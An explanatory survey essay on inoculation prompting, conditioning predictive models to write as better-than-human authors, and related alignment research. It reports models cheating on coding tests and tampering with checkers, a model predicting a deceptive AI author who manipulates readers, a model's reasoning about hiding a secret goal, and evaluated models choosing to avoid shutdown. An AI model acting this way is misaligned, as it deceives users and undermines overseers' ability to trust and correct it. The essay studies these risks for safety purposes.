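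Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, and next-word training changes a network most where its predictions were poor. Suppose the model gives a Spanish reply a 1% chance under a normal prompt and a 99% chance under the instruction. Training then pushes the model toward Spanish about a hundred times less strongly with the instruction than without it. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

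The same trick works on more serious habits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on programming answers that all cheated by handling only the test case shown. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems properly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though the fine-tuning data contained no honest solutions. It had apparently still learned the format and syntax.

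The instruction's wording matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well to stop a model agreeing with users' wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction work much worse. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly produce the bad behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they tested, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The advice failed in the fifth case, where the model had not been trained to follow instructions and none of the instructions made it cheat before training. According to Anthropic's account of the work, longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

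Some of the apparent benefit may not come from the instruction's meaning. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that training with any fixed prompt can make what a model learns, including good habits, depend on that prompt being present. This can't be the whole explanation, because instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* warns that if every example uses the same instruction, the model can lose good habits without the prompt, and prompts that merely resemble the instruction can bring the bad behaviour back. It recommends mixing in clean examples under ordinary prompts so that the model can learn where the boundary lies.

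Even then, anyone who types the original instruction may get the behaviour it describes. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, using inoculation with clean examples mixed in. When they typed the instruction again after training, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful. The rate fell to 0.1% when they replaced the instruction with an invented word that they deleted from the model's vocabulary after training. On two other models, an attacker with access to the models' internals could still recover part of the behaviour, because the method hides the behaviour instead of removing it. The method also failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment.

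Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training data, so an instruction to cheat may lead it to practise cheating instead of solving problems. The published results conflict. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), where models solve number puzzles and can tamper with the program that checks them, two models cheated almost every time during training but almost never after the instruction was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which was testing a competing method, found that inoculated models still cheated in 23% to 45% of cases on its coding tasks, depending on the prompt, and missed most of the accuracy gain that reinforcement learning would have given them. Wichers and colleagues suggest having the model answer under the normal prompt and adding the instruction only when it trains on the answer, which would avoid encouraging it to cheat.

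*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each piece of feedback with the kind of evaluation that produced it. A developer could train under a weak evaluation and then request the behaviour that a stricter one would reward. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

### What the laboratories use

Reinforcement learning remains the standard way to train language models to reason and to follow people's wishes, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic says it regularly uses the method to train its Claude models, including for safety. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of the harm-avoidance exercises were plain conversations. Adding descriptions of software tools to those exercises, even tools the task didn't need, substantially reduced misbehaviour when Claude worked as an agent.

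Laboratories may have stayed with reinforcement learning because labels lost in large private comparisons, or because their software and staff were set up for it, so their choice is only limited evidence against labels. It counts more against labels on a fixed dataset, where Luo and colleagues' results point the same way, than against labels combined with practice, which Lu and colleagues classify as reinforcement learning.

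Developers still use imitation and quality labels in the training stages around reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained Claude on specially written documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the improvement in its behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning. Filtered imitation can also serve as a warm-up. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, it helped the reinforcement learning method GRPO with general reasoning but slightly hurt it in mathematics. Google put quality labels on a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, and Korbak and colleagues cite good results on toxicity.

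The clearest recent use of labels is inoculation. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview in case bad habits from training spread to other situations. In both cases, the label was meant to limit what the model learned from flawed training, while the model's skill still came from reinforcement learning.

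## Can a language model be prompted to write as a better-than-human author?

Quality labels require a developer to score the training text. A user can prompt for high-quality text without such labels, because ordinary text already contains clues to its author's ability, such as a title, a publisher's name or a list of earlier achievements. In 2022 and 2023, several AI safety researchers proposed using these clues to make a model write like an author better than any living human. They usually wanted it to produce research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

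### The proposals

Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, suggested describing a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher and having the model write what that researcher would write. Jose expected this to be safer than building an agent with goals, because prompting selects outcomes by how likely they are rather than how good they are. If the model is prompted for a lot of paperclips, the most likely continuation is that someone buys them from a shop. A powerful agent with the goal of making paperclips might do something far more drastic.

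*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) explores what a prompt for a better-than-human author might contain. The simplest version begins "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher". An overconfident person could write that too, so Jermyn added evidence of ability, first 132 theorems with Alice's proofs. People had already proved those theorems, so the proofs could only show that Alice was as good as the best humans. The next version says that Alice has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. The user can write this prompt without knowing any of the solutions.

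Jermyn also suggested asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently. Jermyn intended this to guard against false reports inside the imagined world, but it would also expose a model that can describe a brilliant mathematician without being able to do the mathematics.

In Jermyn's second proposal, "Patient Research", the imagined authors are ordinary people with much more time. The prompt describes a history in which humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, restricts powerful computer chips and spends 2% of its income on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook that solves alignment, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so the model would continue by writing the textbook. Jermyn would generate several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them.

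A commenter on the post doubted that a model would simulate any of this history, pointing out that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. The proposal relies on those 2,000 years of work. If the model skips them, it has to write the textbook from what it learned in training, and the imagined history only indicates the expected quality. Jermyn acknowledged that the most exciting uses depend on the model staying accurate under very unusual prompts and over long simulated periods.

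Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop these ideas at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They prefer to have the model predict people doing difficult work in a world without powerful AI, and they limit this approach to work that some conceivable person or group of people could produce. If the prompt called for anything better, the model would probably predict an AI author, which they consider dangerous. Within this limit, a text from a research community that had worked for centuries could still be better than anything a living researcher could write.

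### Cameras and hidden causes

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the data it would observe. They borrow a thought experiment about a model that predicts the images from a camera in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the original scene in front of the camera, the image stays the same. A correct prediction of the image therefore doesn't reveal whether the diamond is safe.

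A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write documents and post them online, a program collects them, and developers filter the collection. The model learns about a mathematical proof only through these documents, whether or not the proof is correct.

A prompt gives the model something it might have observed, such as a title, a date or a report that seven experts approved a proof. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. Nobody knows how to condition the model directly on the underlying facts, such as the proof being correct.

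To continue the text well, the model has to infer what probably caused the observation. In one example, a prompt reports that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but if it has the fact that he grew up there, it might infer that there had been an earthquake. The same words can therefore lead to different continuations, depending on what other information the model has.

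Bayes' rule describes the ideal version of this inference:

P(cause | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | cause) × P(cause)

A prompt might contain the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", but Hubinger and colleagues point out that this title would also suit an April Fools' joke. Suppose jokes with such titles outnumber real textbooks by 1,000 to 1. If the user adds that the book did not appear on 1 April, which is true of 1% of the jokes and nearly all the real books, the odds in favour of a joke fall to about 10 to 1. If the user then adds a detailed technical review, and half of the real books but only 1 in 200 jokes get such a review, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of a real book.

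The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Hubinger and colleagues expect fiction and parody to be a manageable problem. The user can keep adding observations until a serious document best explains them. But these additions also make the situation as a whole less probable, which can favour explanations stranger than a joke.

### A title with and without an institution

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this, at zero temperature, on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned with human feedback.

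The first prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". GPT-3.5 replied that there was no single solution and made general remarks about defining goals and considering ethics. This was a sensible prediction, since a paper with that title would probably not contain a solution.

They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center). GPT-3.5 now wrote an introduction describing the report as a full solution, with principles and strategies for building beneficial AI systems.

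The institution's name changed the kind of document the model wrote, but the published passage contains no solution. Hubinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether the passage was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of a report that claims success. The example is only one pair of outputs from a model now several generations old.

### Asking for a text from the future

Hubinger and colleagues originally illustrated the effect with a future date instead of an institution. They removed that example after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

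A forecast of what alignment researchers will write in 2050 could be very useful. But the training data contain no text from 2050, though they do contain present-day text with future dates, such as science fiction. A model prompted for text from 2050 may therefore produce what someone today would write if they were pretending it was 2050. GPT-3.5 tended to do this, using "today" to mean the actual present even when the instructions said otherwise.

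Hubinger and colleagues also asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its answers were erratic, since it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. They conclude only tentatively that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

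They suggest two ways to get real forecasts. A developer could train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always has to predict text written later than what it has seen. Or the developer could label every training document with its true date and web address, then prompt the model for a document with a future date and a reliable address. The second method resembles the source labels described earlier, but it depends on how the model generalises, because the requested date is later than any in the training data.

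A language model that can't predict the future may instead simulate a different version of the present. It will then write only what someone might plausibly write today, even if it is capable of more.

The model may also classify the text as a prompt. A paragraph about a woman who has solved 47 open problems looks more like an instruction to an AI system than a real biography, and the training data probably contain many such instructions. The most likely continuation could then be more of the instruction. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem for commercial reasons, because a model that only extends users' prompts is of little use.

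### The model's ability and the author's

Even if the model infers the intended author, it can't exceed its own ability. Suppose it can solve 70% of a set of problems. If it predicts an author who would solve 40%, it should get about 40% right and make that author's typical mistakes on the rest. If it predicts an author who would solve 95%, it still solves at most 70%, though it may state its wrong answers as confidently as an expert would.

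Asking a model to write as a better author can therefore bring out ability it would not otherwise show, but only up to the model's limit. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with written reviews, a positive review raised the model's maths score only slightly above its level before training, while a negative one lowered it far below that level.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend making increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the results no longer improve. Asking for more than the model can do has no benefit, and it makes an AI a more likely author of the text.

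### Can predicting people take more skill than people have?

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict human text is not necessarily limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author can easily make the list by multiplying primes, but a model that predicts the page from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it, which is extremely hard if the primes are large. The author of a scientific paper copies the results from an experiment, while the model has to predict them. A person might take an hour to write a verse that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per word.

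Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. A model may need to understand both the subject and the person to predict exactly which mistake someone will make. So a model that writes mistakes isn't necessarily bad at the subject, just as an actor can convincingly play a bad chess player without being bad at chess.

This is a good argument that the training objective keeps favouring improvement beyond human ability. It doesn't show how far any real model gets, and Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously can't factor large numbers this way. Critics who replied to the post objected that it describes the training task, while its title is a claim about what the trained models are. They also pointed out that the difficulty of a prediction task depends on how accurate the predictions have to be.

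The argument also leaves open whether a user could elicit the extra skill. A user could type a new number in the same format as the list of primes, and the model's best prediction would be the answer. But when the model imitates a bad chess player, it uses its skill to predict the player's mistake, so the user sees only the mistake. In a superhuman research paper, the skill would have to appear in the text, and no human-written training document contains an example. Requesting a chess rating higher than any in the data has the same problem.

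On this reasoning, a user might do better to choose a kind of document whose author would have learned the answer by observation. If the prompt contains the methods section of a real experiment that nobody has run, the most likely continuation is a forecast of its results. The paper doesn't require a superhuman author, because an ordinary scientist could have written it after running the experiment.

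### Do expert prompts improve answers?

The closest controlled evidence comes from tests of expert-persona prompts, such as "You are an expert in biology". These prompts describe a human expert rather than a superhuman one, and they usually contain no evidence of the expertise.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on nine open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 27 tasks with known answers in areas including science, law and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the best results. When given the persona of an expert in the relevant subfield, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. A Gemma model given the persona of a very narrow specialist got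 worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11%.

Irrelevant details often had a larger effect. Giving the models a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because the team reported the worst result among twelve names or six colours for each task. Still, if naming a colour can change a score significantly, a small gain from the word "expert" may have little to do with expertise.

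Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas made models less accurate on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got the question wrong when prompted to act as a maths expert. Personas did improve performance at writing and at extracting information from text, where tone and format matter more. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

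*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The average grade was 4.390 with no persona and 4.373 with a generic expert persona. The expert persona's answers had more depth (3.823 against 3.638) but less clarity (4.716 against 4.896), and accuracy was practically identical. The expert persona did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests to explain a concept.

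In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks from real conversations in which the user had assigned the model a role. They compared each request with a version that left out the role, and added the same rules to both, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points.

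| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable result | Following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | +18 to +20 | +13 to +16 | −25 to −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +10 | −20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | +4 | −29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | +4 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −5 | −17 |

The role can substantially change an answer's content. In one task about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, adding "as a data scientist" led a model to account for the rarity of sepsis cases in the data and to warn that a standard treatment could be dangerous for patients with brain injuries. Its depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The gains in depth remained when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length, and human graders mostly agreed with the automatic graders on depth.

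But deeper answers aren't necessarily more correct. Ji and colleagues found that the effect on correctness changed direction depending on which model did the grading, so they don't draw a general conclusion from it. They also cite several earlier studies in which personas had small or unpredictable effects on test scores, including a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues, *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*.

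One likely reason for the weak effect on accuracy is that developers have already trained chat models to respond as a competent assistant, so the word "expert" adds little information. None of these experiments tested anything like Jermyn's prompt, whose worked proofs are much stronger evidence of ability than a bare claim. But the experiments are evidence against the simpler hope that naming a better author draws out a lot of hidden knowledge.

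### Do chat models still predict authors?

The proposals assume that a model treats a description of the author as evidence about who wrote the text. This is most plausible for a model that has only learned to predict documents. Chat models get further training on instructions and human preferences. Hubinger and colleagues think many of them may still be predictive models but are unsure, especially when the further training used reinforcement learning.

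A model that predicts what an author would write should do worse when the author has only primary-school education, even if the model knows the answer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests of less educated personas offer some evidence of this. The largest Llama and Gemma models' scores followed the persona's level of education on 51% to 88% of tasks. Most smaller models and all the Qwen models showed no clear relationship on most tasks.

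The average effect across all the models was also small, with each additional level of education in the persona raising accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. People with a university education would outperform people with only primary schooling by far more than this on questions about physics or law. The models therefore seem to answer mainly as a capable assistant, with a slight adjustment for the persona.

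Hu and colleagues found even less sign of author prediction in two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Almost any persona improved the models' answers on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona that matched the subject helped little or no more than an unrelated one. The extra text apparently led the models to reason at greater length, whichever persona it described.

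Ji and colleagues' results fit either view. Models with an assigned role more often added statistics, institutions and citations that nothing in the conversation supported. A predictor might do this because expert documents usually contain such details. But the difference disappeared after the team adjusted for the length of the answers, so the models may have invented more because they wrote more. The broken rules also have two possible explanations. A model assigned the role of a cardiologist might use commas despite a ban because a real cardiologist's guidelines would contain them, or it might overlook the ban because the role gives it another instruction to follow.

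The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a model a predictor confuses two levels of description. At the level where AI predicts the next token, people predict their next sensory input, yet nobody thinks this fully describes how people reason. Calling a chat model a predictor therefore doesn't tell us how it will respond to a prompt about Alice. The model might infer that the author is exceptional, or it might take the 47 solved problems as an instruction to sound authoritative.

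A model without the extra training would be a fairer test of the proposals, but it is harder to use. Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their prompts on the original GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. At zero temperature, it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised passages. But it too seemed to predict that a paper called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" would not contain one.

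## What if the model expects a superhuman text to come from another AI?

The more impressive the text that a prompt describes, the fewer people could have written it, and at some point an AI becomes the more likely author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which almost certainly came from top human players in 1990 but from a chess program by 2022. A model asked to continue a game that strong from 2022 should therefore predict a program's moves.

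Expecting a superhuman text to come from another AI is harmless in chess, but it may not be in research. If a prompt describes a text as a complete solution to AI alignment, the model may infer that a powerful AI wrote it. That AI might have its own aims, and might publish a flawed solution to manipulate its readers. A model that accurately predicted the text would reproduce the manipulation.

### How the odds shift

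Bayes' rule shows how quickly the likely author can change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with a 0.1% probability that an AI wrote the text, or 1,000 AI authors and 999,000 human authors in every million. An AI author would have a 50% chance of producing a text as good as the prompt describes.

| Text requested | Chance that a human author produces it | Matching texts by AI | Matching texts by people | AI share |
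|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| Exceptional | 0.001% | 500 | 10 | 98% |

The AI authors are the same in both rows. Their share rises because the second request rules out nearly all the people.

An AI author isn't necessarily malign. If one in ten AI authors would deceive their readers, the chance of a deceptive author is about 0.5% for the good text and 10% for the exceptional one. The fraction of deceptive AI authors depends on how AI development goes in the world the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that prompting for such texts is safe if AI systems are likely to turn out well anyway, and dangerous if they aren't. So it doesn't lower the overall risk unless users can steer the model away from malign AI authors.

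They also argue that the predictor can be dangerous without being very capable. If a human researcher tried to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, nobody should follow the advice, even though a human wrote it. The training data doesn't have to contain text from such an AI either, because a good predictor gives some probability to things it has never seen.

This argument is better evidence about the text's purpose than about its effect. A weak predictor can produce advice meant to mislead, but its ability limits how clever the deception can be, and a careful reader might notice. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such an output is always fatal. That assumption is cautious for planning, but the comparison with a human researcher doesn't support a claim that strong.

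### What has changed since 2023

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, an AI that could do outstanding original research was hypothetical. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and machine-written text has become common online. A model given Jermyn's prompt about Alice, who has solved 47 open problems, would now be more likely to infer that she is an AI than a person. If the starting probability of an AI author in the example rises from 0.1% to 10%, the AI share of the merely good texts rises from 5% to 85%.

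The same change may make an AI author less alarming, because much of the machine-written text online comes from ordinary assistants doing ordinary tasks, and a model that predicts an AI author may write like one of them. A text beyond anything that known AI systems have produced is a harder case, because the model then has to infer what a stronger AI would be like. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's related 2025 warning that models might behave much worse once they classify themselves as superhuman AI, which their training text seems to portray far more negatively than present-day assistants.

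### Can a careful prompt rule out AI authors?

The most direct remedy is to describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. The model only has to assign these events a reasonable probability.

A prompt supplies observations, such as news reports of the war, which a superintelligent AI that already existed could fake. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% probability to an AI that exists now and would fake whatever the prompt describes. If the war had a 1% chance of happening naturally, the AI accounts for about 9% of the cases in which the reports appear. If the war had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the AI accounts for about 91%. Details added to keep AI out of the story can make it less likely to happen naturally, and with enough of them, a hidden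 AI becomes the most likely explanation for the reports.

The relevant probabilities are also the model's, not the user's. A user might consider nuclear war fairly likely, while a model with a better grasp of international politics assigns it a probability near zero.

A developer could lower the starting probability that a text comes from an AI by training only on text from before powerful AI existed, but this discards a lot of useful data. Alternatively, the developer could train on everything and write a prompt that describes a different past, such as Jermyn's history in which humanity restricts AI research from the year 2000. But the training data would still cover what really happened after 2000, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence that someone has tampered with the record.

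Another option is to remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. The filter has to be nearly perfect, because any AI text that gets through teaches the model that such text occurs. Filtering has become harder as machine-written text has spread. A malign AI could still influence the filtered data through what it persuades people to write.

Users could also split a large problem into parts and ask for, say, one year of human research on each part in separate runs. Each request is small enough that humans could plausibly have done the work. But users can't feed the results of one run into the next, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is much less plausible than the same research taking a year. The method therefore suits problems that many people can work on in parallel, not those that need a long chain of discoveries. Risk can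 also build up across runs. If each run independently has a 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, the chance that at least one of a hundred runs will do so is about 63%.

The author's identity matters much less for a machine-checkable proof, since the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. This suits mathematics, but Hubinger and colleagues note that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. A plan for aligning an AI system is a typical example of an output they can't verify this way.

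Finally, the user could let the model expect an AI author and try to make that author trustworthy, for instance by writing in the prompt that every major laboratory has adopted a particular safe method. The user would need a good idea of what that method is, and could then consider building the safe AI directly. Hubinger and colleagues see this approach mainly as a backup in case the other conditions fail to rule out an AI author.

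### The "max human" ceiling

Remedies that aim for a human author all stop working when no conceivable person or group could have written the text. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit "max human". A prompt that asks for text above this limit practically guarantees an AI author, whatever else it contains.

They think prompting without precautions might become unsafe as soon as a user asks for more than a typical person could do. Careful conditions are meant to raise that limit to the level of the most capable humans. They say developers would need other methods beyond that level, and they don't expect the approach to work for AI of unlimited ability.

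The ceiling may be lower in practice than the definition suggests, because it depends on who probably wrote a text rather than on who could have written it. For example, people might have proved a difficult conjecture after another century of work, so a proof of it is below max human. But if AI systems already prove such conjectures, the most likely author of the next proof is no longer a person.

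The table of invented odds also explains the advice never to ask for more than the model can do. If the model can only write the good text, asking for the exceptional one doesn't improve the quality, but it raises the probability of an AI author from 5% to 98%.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A predictor can be dangerous even when it has no AI author to imitate, because people act on its forecasts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that the stock market will decline, and the market declines only because investors see the forecast and sell.

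Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate. In an invented example, depositors at a shaky bank stay calm if they see a low forecast of failure, and the bank fails 10% of the time. If they see a high forecast, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate. A model that chooses forecasts to maximize its predictive accuracy would publish 99%, because the outcome is then almost certain.

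Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model would behave like this. The model's forecasts never affected its historical training data, so training neither rewards nor penalises taking such effects into account. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a model that does take them into account, because it would steer the world towards predictability, and predictable worlds aren't generally good. They point out, for example, that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. If people refuse to act on forecasts that look bad, such a model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good.

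One proposal is to ask the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its forecast. In the bank example, the depositors would then stay calm and the correct forecast would be 10%. But it would be strange for people to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that a hidden AI has already taken control.

People could provide an innocent explanation by committing in advance to discard the forecast if a random number generator gave a particular result, then stating in the prompt that it did. But the model would see only a report of the number, which an AI could have faked. Other AI systems might also anticipate the forecast and pass on its influence. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, which is even harder than excluding malign AI.

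### Do real models infer authors this way?

The argument about AI authors assumes that a model infers who probably wrote a text and continues it accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues give an early example. GPT-3.5 generated a bland essay under the title "The future of AI". When they prompted it afterward for the essay's author, it answered "an AI writer". When they prompted it for the author before the essay began, it answered "Sophia". The essay may have changed the model's prediction, but GPT-3.5 had also been trained as an assistant, which might have made it more likely to identify itself as an AI.

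*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects stronger evidence. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if its character lived in the nineteenth century. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain both results by arguing that training makes the model more like the kind of character who would have written the examples.

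Marks and colleagues also describe a test in which researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal. The model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The model apparently drew on stories to fill in an unknown AI's motives, which is the step Hubinger and colleagues worry about. But the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, and repeating a cliché about paperclips is very different from writing a convincing manipulation.

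Other evidence suggests that a trained assistant is no longer a pure predictor. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message rather than reply to it. The message said a coin flip would decide whether the user posed an easy probability problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water. The model gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across many variations of the test, the model with only its initial training usually gave each result about 50%, as a good predictor should. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that later training merely conditions the original predictor.

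### Does text about AI shape what a model does?

A model that draws on stories to fill in an AI's character should behave differently if the stories change. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

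The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Similar situations | New situations |
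|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new situations. Extra bad examples made only a small difference, and only in situations like those in the documents. The benefit of good examples lasted through further training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen it early on.

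The models were small, the questions were multiple choice, and the team trained each version only once. The team didn't test the kind of reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now use, and the good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The results support part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, since what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves when it plays an AI. But the team told the models that they were AI assistants, so the results can't show whether a model asked for an exceptional text would infer an AI author on its own.

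Text about people can have similar effects. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on different sets of synthetic articles and reports about how people use AI chatbots. The sets described the same tasks, but in one the users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them.

Each copy then played a game in which it started with $10 and could send some of it to a partner. The amount sent tripled, and the partner could return part of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the copy trained on exploitative users sent a person $0.08 on average, while the copy trained on helpful users sent about $4.30. The copy trained on exploitative users sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so it distrusted people specifically.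 Training on text about misaligned AI didn't reproduce this pattern.

The documents contained no instructions for playing the game. The models learned a claim about the world from invented articles and behaved as if it were true.

### A predictor that records who said what

Scientist AI is a proposal for a predictor that would treat such articles as claims to assess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a system that answers questions about the world, not one that continues human text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a detailed design for its central part, the Predictor:

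1. Before training, a program rewrites the data so that most of it records who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data record that the company made this statement on a certain date, and leave open whether the product is safe.
2. During training, a second component proposes explanations for each statement. One of them must always be that the statement is true. The Predictor estimates how probable each explanation is, given all the data.
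3. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its forecasts.
4. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

A language model given the title of an alignment textbook has to predict what the textbook's author would write, and that author may be a deceptive AI. A user of Scientist AI would instead ask how probable it is that a particular method works. The Predictor can allow for deception when it weighs an author's statements, without having to write as a deceptive author itself.

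The design deals with self-fulfilling forecasts separately. The Predictor estimates what would happen if people saw each possible forecast. If more than one forecast would come true, as with the bank, a separate program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

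A Predictor picked at random before training, from all the possible ones that make errors of a given size, has some chance of being dangerous. R is the highest that chance gets for any size of error, and C is the most that training could multiply it by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are invented, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated errors, all of which hide the same danger. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or any agent someone builds on top of the Predictor.

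Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay so detached. Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong replied that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like persistent goals could arise wherever its picture of the world was wrong. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the same forum, argues that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents.

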